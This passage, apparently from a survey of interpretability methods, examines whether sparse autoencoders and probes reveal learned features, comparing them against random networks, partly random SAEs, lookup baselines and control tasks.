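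With 100 latents per SAE, the researchers could have missed a small difference at the larger sizes, and they repeated the experiment with several random seeds only for the smallest model. But the main result held with ten times as much training data for two of the models, and with SAEs of different widths for a third. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random models with similar accuracy. The models with matched weight sizes resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 models did, which suggests that some apparent effects of training are only effects of weight size.

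The auto-interpretability score was also insensitive to SAE quality. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained tiny SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but their latents got about the same scores.

### A measure that does separate them

Heap and colleagues expected the random models' latents to be simpler, and measured this with the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent. Take the passages in which the latent fires most strongly, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. Then, measured in bits,

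$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more general ideas. In the random models it was lower and didn't rise this way. For example, a latent at layer 20 of one random model fired on "Stark" in passages about the town of Starkville, a lighting firm and Tony Stark. A latent at layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about local economic growth.

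High entropy isn't good in itself. The control's latents had high entropy throughout because they fired on all sorts of tokens, but nobody could describe the pattern. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions. In the random models, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Entropy is therefore useful alongside the auto-interpretability score, because the average score alone doesn't distinguish a latent that fires on the word "Stark" from a more abstract feature. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and it is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a latent for a list of unrelated words would also have high entropy.

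### Why would a random network have readable features?

One possibility is that the text already has the right structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an embedding $x$ is a sum of a few features out of many, so that $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how active each feature is and is mostly zeros, and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

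The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE trained on $Wx$ could find them as before.

The other possibility is that random networks create some sparsity of their own. Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features packed into 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and a second dataset of unstructured Gaussian noise. SAEs trained on the raw data could represent the structured dataset with far fewer active latents than the noise. After both datasets passed through a random two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, and even the noise was fairly easy to represent sparsely. Passing real word embeddings through a random network also made them easier to represent sparsely.

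The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers. But sparsity alone probably can't account for the readable descriptions, because the descriptions were nearly useless in the control, where tokens had no stable embeddings. A latent can be about the word "Stark" only if the network receives something consistent whenever "Stark" appears.

### Chess, where training did matter

SAEs gave a different result on models of board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied a small transformer trained only on the written moves of 16 million chess games. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had shown that a linear probe could read the position of the pieces from its activations.

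This gave the researchers a list of 768 features to look for, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each feature, they found the latent that detected it best and calculated that latent's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects. They then averaged the scores. They also tried to rebuild whole boards, using only latents whose detections were correct at least 95% of the time on a separate set of 1,000 games.

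Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted considerably more of this structure from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. They suggest that the difference lies in the data. Meaningful concepts in language, such as "serendipitous", are usually rare, so a method that looks for rare features will often find meaningful ones, but useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

The scoring method probably matters too. No single token contains the positions of the pieces after 30 moves, so a model has to compute them from the moves so far. Karvonen and colleagues saw many latents that merely detected particular tokens, even in the trained model. Those latents would get high auto-interpretability scores because they are easy to describe, but they add little to a score based on the state of the board. If this explanation is right, SAEs on language models might also pass the test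 when scored on information that the model has to compute.

### Doesn't a random network compute something?

Someone could object that a method should find features in a random network, because the network turns inputs into outputs by definite steps and a good method should describe them. Heap and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They note that an SAE that finds a "Stark" latent in a random transformer may be correctly describing what the transformer does, which is to pass on information about its input. Binder and colleagues' example of the lake is the same objection applied to saliency maps.

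Comparison with a random network can refute a claim about learning, but readable results on the random network aren't enough reason to reject a method. A latent may fire on Stark in both networks. To claim that training taught the model this feature, or that the SAE has found the model's learned concepts, we need to show a difference between the two. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, but that the average auto-interpretability score doesn't establish it.

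### What a statistical correction can and can't remove

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction between false findings that are easy to remove and those that aren't. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. At each layer, they found the main directions in which the activations varied and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. As in the dead salmon scan, these were false positives from running many tests, and a standard correction for multiple testing removes them.

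That correction doesn't help when a probe really can predict sentiment from random activations, as in the experiment described earlier. Those cases require a comparison with random networks. The researchers made the same comparison for probes that label parts of speech. BERT did well at every layer compared with always guessing the most common label, but only its middle layers did significantly better than 100 random copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was available from the tokens themselves.

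The paper's main argument is that a deeper problem would remain even if everyone ran these tests. Often several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. To define it, the paper treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the network, such as "what will the output be if we set this neuron to zero?" The average error of the explanation is

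$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the range of questions, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error.

In the toy network with nodes A and B, ablation alone can't identify the circuit, because several candidates tie with zero error. Further interventions can break the tie. If a candidate is exactly right, adding questions can only shrink the set of candidates that fit perfectly. More data on the same question won't break the tie, because the tied circuits make identical predictions about it. Preferring the simplest circuit won't either, because A and B are interchangeable.

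Comparison with a random network can't distinguish between the tied circuits, because all of them might beat it easily. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, rather than only the one the method returned. That is simple with two nodes, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the candidates apart. The paper acknowledges that finding those interventions is an open problem.

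### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interventions don't protect against false findings if the explanation is too flexible. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to look at four symbols and decide whether the first pair and the second pair both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm computes P, whether the first two symbols are equal, and Q, whether the last two are, then checks whether P equals Q.

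To test for P, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations that supposedly hold P with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

But P may not be encoded in particular neurons. The researcher therefore trains an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. The researcher makes the swap in those coordinates, then converts the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps, so they look for P along certain directions.

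Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm without this restriction, under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer can produce every possible output. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the activations, work out P itself, and write back activations that produce the required answer, so the map implements the algorithm and the network only has to carry the information.

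This also happened in practice. Using non-linear maps, the researchers aligned small random networks with the algorithm at over 80% accuracy. They aligned random language models at 100% accuracy on the task of completing "John gave an apple to" with the right name, even though those models can't do the task. They could also align the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either.

Linear maps avoid the problem because they are too simple to compute the algorithm themselves. But this relies on networks storing information linearly, and there is good evidence that some features are stored in other ways. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss those features, while one who allows any map will find every algorithm in every network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They found that the map needed for a perfect score became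 simpler as Pythia trained, so comparing how complex a map the trained and random networks need may be more informative than comparing their best scores.

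## Do trained sparse autoencoders beat partly random ones?

The experiments on untrained transformers randomised the network and then trained the SAE as usual. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. If an SAE needs training to find a network's features, one that can barely move away from its random starting point should do much worse than a fully trained one. They found that it did only slightly worse, or no worse, on several popular metrics.

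### What training changes in an SAE

An SAE takes an activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent and determines when each latent fires. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries of $z$ to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent, which is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise

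$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $S(z)$ is a penalty that grows as more latents fire, or as they fire more strongly, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Several designs instead limit the number of active latents directly. TopK allows $k$ active latents for each input, while BatchTopK allows an average of $k$ per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets values below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct $x$ using only the first part of its dictionary.

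Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the activations' total variance. The loss does not reward decoder columns for matching features that the network uses. Researchers hope that the SAE will learn those features anyway by reconstructing activations sparsely and accurately.

### Three partly random SAEs

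Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each of which restricts a different part of the SAE:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent writes | When latents fire and how strongly |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent reads | The direction each latent writes, plus biases and thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each written direction | The whole encoder, and each written direction within limits |

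Each of these is only partly random. In the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one of the two language models in the study, the encoder and decoder each have about 170 million parameters, so freezing one still leaves about 170 million to train.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn even more. Its columns must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, so each can rotate by up to 37 degrees. If $r$ is a column's starting direction, training can turn it into

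$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$, which makes this a much weaker restriction than freezing the decoder completely.

### The results, baseline by baseline

The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 latents per activation dimension, so the Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, and most of the main results are for SAEs with about 160 latents active at a time.

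For the auto-interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents, using up to 15 passages for each. Each description was then tested on 100 other passages, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

For sparse probing, the researchers picked the one or five latents whose average activation differed most between examples with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. They then trained a probe on those latents alone, and guessing would again score 0.5.

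The causal editing test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, the researchers replace some of the values of the latents active on "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

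These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

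The paper's headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for full training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. On auto-interpretability it scored 0.87 against 0.90, though the detailed results put its score at 0.88. The probing figure is for the frozen decoder, which scored 0.69 against 0.72. No single baseline matched full training on every metric, and the soft-frozen decoder had the lowest probing score when the probe could use five latents.

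The frozen decoder in the table also benefited from information about the real activations. Its directions came from a random distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so they tended to point where activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, its explained variance was only 0.43.

For auto-interpretability, the frozen encoder is the most revealing baseline, because the score depends only on when a latent fires. The frozen encoder is random, so each latent fires when the activation lies far enough along a random direction. About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7, and one of the best responded to the names of sports teams. Some random directions therefore look meaningful, but most score much lower than the average latent of a fully trained SAE.

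"Match" somewhat overstates how well the partly random SAEs did overall. Across both models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three runs per SAE, these tests could easily have missed small differences in the other comparisons.

The editing results are also less general than they look. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never alter the intended fact and would always preserve the others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats layer 12 as the only informative site for this test.

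### How can random directions reconstruct an activation?

We might expect a dictionary of 73,728 random directions to contain something close to every feature by luck. It doesn't. In $n$ dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least $t$ with a given feature is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions, the expected number that close is at most $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting this equal to 1 gives the approximate cosine of the nearest one:

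$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

With 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it. That is an angle of 84 degrees, so the two are almost perpendicular, and the random direction on its own could reconstruct only about 1% of the feature's squared length.

A frozen dictionary has to combine many weak matches instead. For any given activation, the 160 best-aligned of the 73,728 random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.066 with it. When the SAE adds them together, the parts that point along the activation accumulate, while the rest point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. If we scale the sum as well as possible, the share of the activation it reconstructs is roughly

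$$\frac{A}{1 + A}, \qquad A = 160 \times 0.066^2 \approx 0.7$$

which comes to 0.41. The uniformly random frozen decoder achieved 0.43, so simply picking the best-aligned directions would do nearly as well as its trained encoder. An explained variance of 0.43 therefore requires no knowledge of the network's features. Full training leaves 15% of the variance unexplained instead of 57%, so the learned directions clearly help with reconstruction, whatever they represent.

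The soft-frozen decoder is a different case. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of its columns is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that its good scores come from tiny adjustments to nearly fixed random directions. It is true that no column can be expected to line up exactly with a given feature. But a column that starts with a cosine of 0.10 can rotate towards the feature until the cosine is

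$$0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.995 \approx 0.68$$

That is a large change, and even smaller rotations matter. When the researchers tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which allows only 18 degrees of movement, explained variance was still 0.69, compared with 0.43 for uniformly random directions that couldn't move. Causal editing scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the fixed directions. The soft-frozen results are therefore weak evidence that learned directions are unimportant, because much of this baseline's performance came from learning.

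Korznikov and colleagues have another reason to think SAEs stay close to their starting points. When they trained a JumpReLU SAE without restrictions, its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder columns had hardly moved by then. This suggests that good reconstruction comes early, but the later changes may still help in finding features.

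### A test where the features are known

Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's true features to compare with an SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents on them. They counted a feature as recovered if any decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

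In the more realistic version, a few features were active often and most were rare. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was active equally often, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance and recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

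Luck can't explain even the 7–9%, so the SAEs did learn real features, though only a small share of them. By the same formula, the nearest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.40 with a given feature. The chance that any of them reaches 0.8 is less than one in ten billion.

TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to identify nearly every feature, so the other SAEs didn't fail for lack of it. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in how it distributes the active latents, yet it recovered almost nothing in the setting where TopK recovered almost everything. We can't predict from explained variance which design will find the features.

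The artificial features fired independently of one another, which features in a language model presumably don't, so the researchers repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 between each true feature and its closest latent, depending on the sparsity setting. The other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50, despite explaining 77–89% of the variance.

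On real activations, freezing parts of a TopK SAE did about as little damage as freezing parts of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the setup was simplified. They may be right, but TopK could also have recovered more of Gemma's features without the metrics detecting it.

### Do SAEs learn little, or can't the metrics tell?

Korznikov and colleagues write in the November 2026 version of their paper that the results suggest current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They make a narrower claim in their summary in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference held earlier that year, where they write that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The narrower claim has much better support.

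Dictionaries with no training at all do worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding terms, for example between libraries of formal mathematics or between languages. The researchers also tried replacing the SAE's encoder with a random one that had the same 131,072 latents and the same sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random one did worse than the model's raw activations every time. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, the names a language model gave to SAE latents predicted the latents' behaviour better than the names it gave to latents from a random dictionary. An SAE with one frozen random matrix can do well because the trained matrix makes up for much of what the random one lacks.

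Some tests also separate trained SAEs from half-frozen ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work by Makelov and colleagues on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They measured how well editing only a few SAE latents could reproduce the effect of switching to a different prompt. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than fully trained ones. RAVEL is less demanding in this respect because it trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so a large, well-chosen group of latents can score well even if none of them represents a single fact.

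In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoders were random and frozen, to find out which results depended on learning. The SAEs were trained on satellite data that a model had compressed into 64 numbers per patch of land. The median number was related to 12 of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, while 88% of SAE latents were related to at most one. Latents in an SAE with a frozen random decoder were also related to few groups, so the low count came from sparsity rather than from a learned dictionary. Most of the latents matched none of the 20 groups, so a low count doesn't mean that a latent represents one clear concept. Learned directions were necessary only for reconstruction, where the trained SAEs left about an eighth as much variance unexplained as those with random decoders.

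### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Small gaps between SAEs are hard to interpret without knowing how much a benchmark's scores vary by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the smallest difference between two single runs that we can trust at the 95% level is

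$$t_{0.025,\,4} \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, the smallest gap that a single run of each SAE can reliably detect is 0.035, which is larger than the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found. For auto-interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so their gap of about 0.03 would probably be real, though they used a somewhat different procedure. For RAVEL it is only 0.004. These thresholds account only for the noise from repeating the test. When Korznikov and colleagues retrained the SAE, its editing score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05, far more than the 0.008 by which the soft-frozen decoder scored higher.

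A test can also give consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their test scores with how well their directions matched the true features. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to better SAEs, but it saturated early. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between an SAE's latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with similar probing accuracy can therefore differ much more in the quality of their features. The soft-frozen decoder's columns can reach a cosine of 0.68, which is about the average for many ordinary SAEs in this test.

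Chanin's most damaging results concern two tests that Korznikov and colleagues didn't use, both of which remove latents and measure the effect on probes. On spurious correlation removal, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On targeted probe perturbation, SAEs often scored worse the longer they trained. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. The best test in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even that didn't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. The audit couldn't compare auto-interpretability or RAVEL with known features because both need real language, and these are the two metrics on which the soft-frozen decoder came closest to full training.

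Benchmark scores are also insensitive to the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens for the same number of steps. Reconstruction and probing scores changed little, and SAEs trained on less data often got better auto-interpretability scores. But the latents changed a great deal. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the one trained on 500 million, compared with 29% for the SAE trained on 50 million. Benchmark scores can therefore stay nearly the same while an SAE's dictionary changes almost completely. This doesn't show that the SAE trained on the most data found the true features, because two SAEs can agree and both be wrong.

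Checking whether latents reappear in a second training run can reveal problems that readable descriptions of the latents don't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 got high auto-interpretability scores even though their latents didn't recur in SAEs trained with different seeds.

Average scores can also make SAEs look better than they are. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much each latent contributes to the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, which had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total. The latents that contributed most were generally harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. A random sample of 200 latents would contain few of them, so an SAE could get a high average score even if the latents that matter most for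 explaining a given output were among its worst.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend testing new SAE designs against all three baselines, trained on the same data with the same settings, repeating the runs with several seeds where possible, and judging each metric separately. Training the baselines roughly quadruples the compute, but each of their SAEs took only about 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

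## Is the method only recognising particular words?

A probe can score well just by memorising which label goes with which word. Suppose it has to label the part of speech of each word in a text. "The" is almost always a determiner and "of" a preposition. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can learn a label for each word and get most answers right, even if the model computes nothing about grammar. Single components raise the same problem. A neuron that seems to respond to medical text may respond only to the word "patient", in which case it will also fire on "please be patient".

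### The lookup baseline

The simplest check is a lookup baseline, which uses no neural network. It counts how often each word has each label in the training data, then gives every occurrence of a word in the test data that word's most common label. Words that weren't in the training data get the most common label overall.

Here is an invented example with only two words, which have the same proportions of nouns and verbs in training and test data:

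| Word | Verb | Noun | Lookup answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 45 | 15 | verb | 45 of 60 |
| table | 2 | 38 | noun | 38 of 40 |

The lookup is right 83% of the time, while always answering "noun" would be right 53% of the time. A probe that scores 88% is therefore 35 percentage points better than always answering "noun" but only 5 points better than the lookup. It removes 5 of the lookup's 17 points of error, or about 29%.

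Those 5 points are a net figure. The probe might label 10 of the 15 noun uses of "run" correctly but get 5 of the verb uses wrong, so it's worth reporting accuracy separately for the occurrences that the lookup gets right and those it gets wrong.

### Control tasks

The lookup baseline measures how far word identity could take any method. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how easily a particular probe can memorise words. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech label and kept it for every occurrence, whatever the sentence. If "table" drew "adverb", it was an adverb everywhere. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. No rule of grammar predicts them, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

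$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and about 40,000 training sentences with 45 possible labels. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
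| Linear, 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. Most of the extra capacity was useless for grammar, since cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, didn't reliably help.

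Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, finding which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control, they randomly gave each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with a large hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the arbitrary rules, so its selectivity was negative.

Selectivity can also change the conclusion of a comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, because the probe was less able to memorise words from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on word identity when it used the trained layer.

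### What does selectivity show?

High selectivity shows that a probe learns the real labels more easily than arbitrary ones, but the probe could still be looking up individual words. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. At layer 0 of BERT Base, where the representation contains no information from other words, a linear probe was 93.4% accurate and had a selectivity of 34.8 points. Selectivity was probably high because plural nouns have similar embeddings, which helps a probe learn the real labels but not random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in presenting high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

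Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. They also argued that when only a linear probe finds a difference between two representations, the two may differ in how accessible the information is rather than in whether they contain it. With the larger probe, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% and the untrained network 97.1%.

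They proposed measuring how much more the activations reveal about the label than the word alone does:

$$\text{gain} = H(Y \mid W) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $W$ is the word, $R$ is the activation, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the invented example, knowing the word leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty on average, so the gain from the activations can't exceed 0.60 bits. This measure is similar to the lookup baseline, but uses probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.

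The two criteria, selectivity and gain, are more alike than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows mathematically that their errors are very similar if both use cross-entropy, a score based on the probability that the probe gives to the right label. In experiments on three languages, selectivity measured by accuracy and gain measured by cross-entropy ranked probes differently, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.16. But switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within a single criterion changed the rankings about as much.

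Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Its control accuracy fell when the researchers used a random model, so some of its success at memorising had come from the trained model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same linear probe scored between about 65% and 76% on random labels, depending on the representation.

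Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that stores a separate answer for thousands of words takes more bits to describe than one that uses a simple rule. They tested this measure with one of Hewitt and Liang's least selective probes and found that the measure didn't need the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

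### Testing on new words

Another way to prevent memorisation is to test the probe on words it has never seen. The researcher has to split the vocabulary so that each word appears in only the training data or only the test data. Holding back some sentences isn't enough, because most of their words will also appear in the training sentences.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read off how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". No word appeared in more than one data split. The probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of the models tested, although the accuracy of the models' own answers was mostly close to the 33% expected from guessing.

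Datta and colleagues argue that control tasks don't apply to this design. The control label for a new word is a fresh random draw, so every probe would have chance accuracy on the control task, and selectivity would only measure how far the real accuracy is above chance. This follows from a limit that Hewitt and Liang had already noted, that a probe can do better than chance on the control task only for words that also occur in the training data.

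The argument is right about whole words, but new words can contain familiar pieces. A model might divide "counting" into "count" and "ing", and a probe that reads the activation at "ing" may have been trained on that token in many other words. Datta and colleagues also tested individual tokens, with no token in more than one data split, and accuracy in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B was above 90%. Memorising tokens can't explain that result, though token length might explain a little of it, since longer tokens tend to contain more of any given letter.

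### Keeping the words the same

Minimal pairs keep the words fixed and change the property being tested. "They run a shop" and "they went for a run" both contain "run", as a verb in the first and a noun in the second. A method that only looks up the word has to give both the same label, so it gets exactly one of the two right. Claims about whole sentences can be tested with pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which have identical word counts but different meanings.

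When there aren't enough natural pairs, a better control task can serve a similar purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one that controls for a different shortcut. The probes predicted whether activations from a model's chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases. Their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

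The same design would work for words. In the invented example, we could shuffle the 45 verb labels and 15 noun labels among the 60 occurrences of "run", and do the same for "table". A probe that uses only the word's identity would score 83% on both the real and the shuffled labels. A probe that scored higher on the real labels would have to be using something else as well. We couldn't draw this conclusion if we gave each word a single random label.

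### Parts of speech in SAE latents

Bondielli and colleagues applied several of these checks in their study of parts of speech in Llama-3-8B. Macro F1 in these results is the average F1 score across the 17 categories, with rare categories counting as much as common ones:

| What the probe received | Labels | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, layer 30 | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw activations, layer 30 | Real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
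| Embeddings, layer 0 | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, layer 30 | Random for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The embeddings matched the latents without any context, which suggests that word identity plays more than the minor role the paper infers from the 34-point gap in accuracy between real and random labels. The raw activations at layer 30 removed about a third of the error that the embeddings left. This suggests that the model does use context to work out parts of speech, but the SAE probe's overall score doesn't show that benefit. The SAE probe and the embedding probe may still make different mistakes, so comparing them on ambiguous words such as "drink" would help to settle whether the latents add anything.

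The latents also seem to depend heavily on particular words. For each part of speech, the researchers chose a group of latents large enough that 95% of its examples activated at least one of them. The groups still fired reliably on new sentences, but those sentences shared much of their vocabulary with the old ones. The groups were also not very specific. The average noun activated about 2.8 of the 17 groups, and the average adverb about 4.4. Latents for verbs also fired on nouns with the same spelling, as in "to drink" and "the drink".

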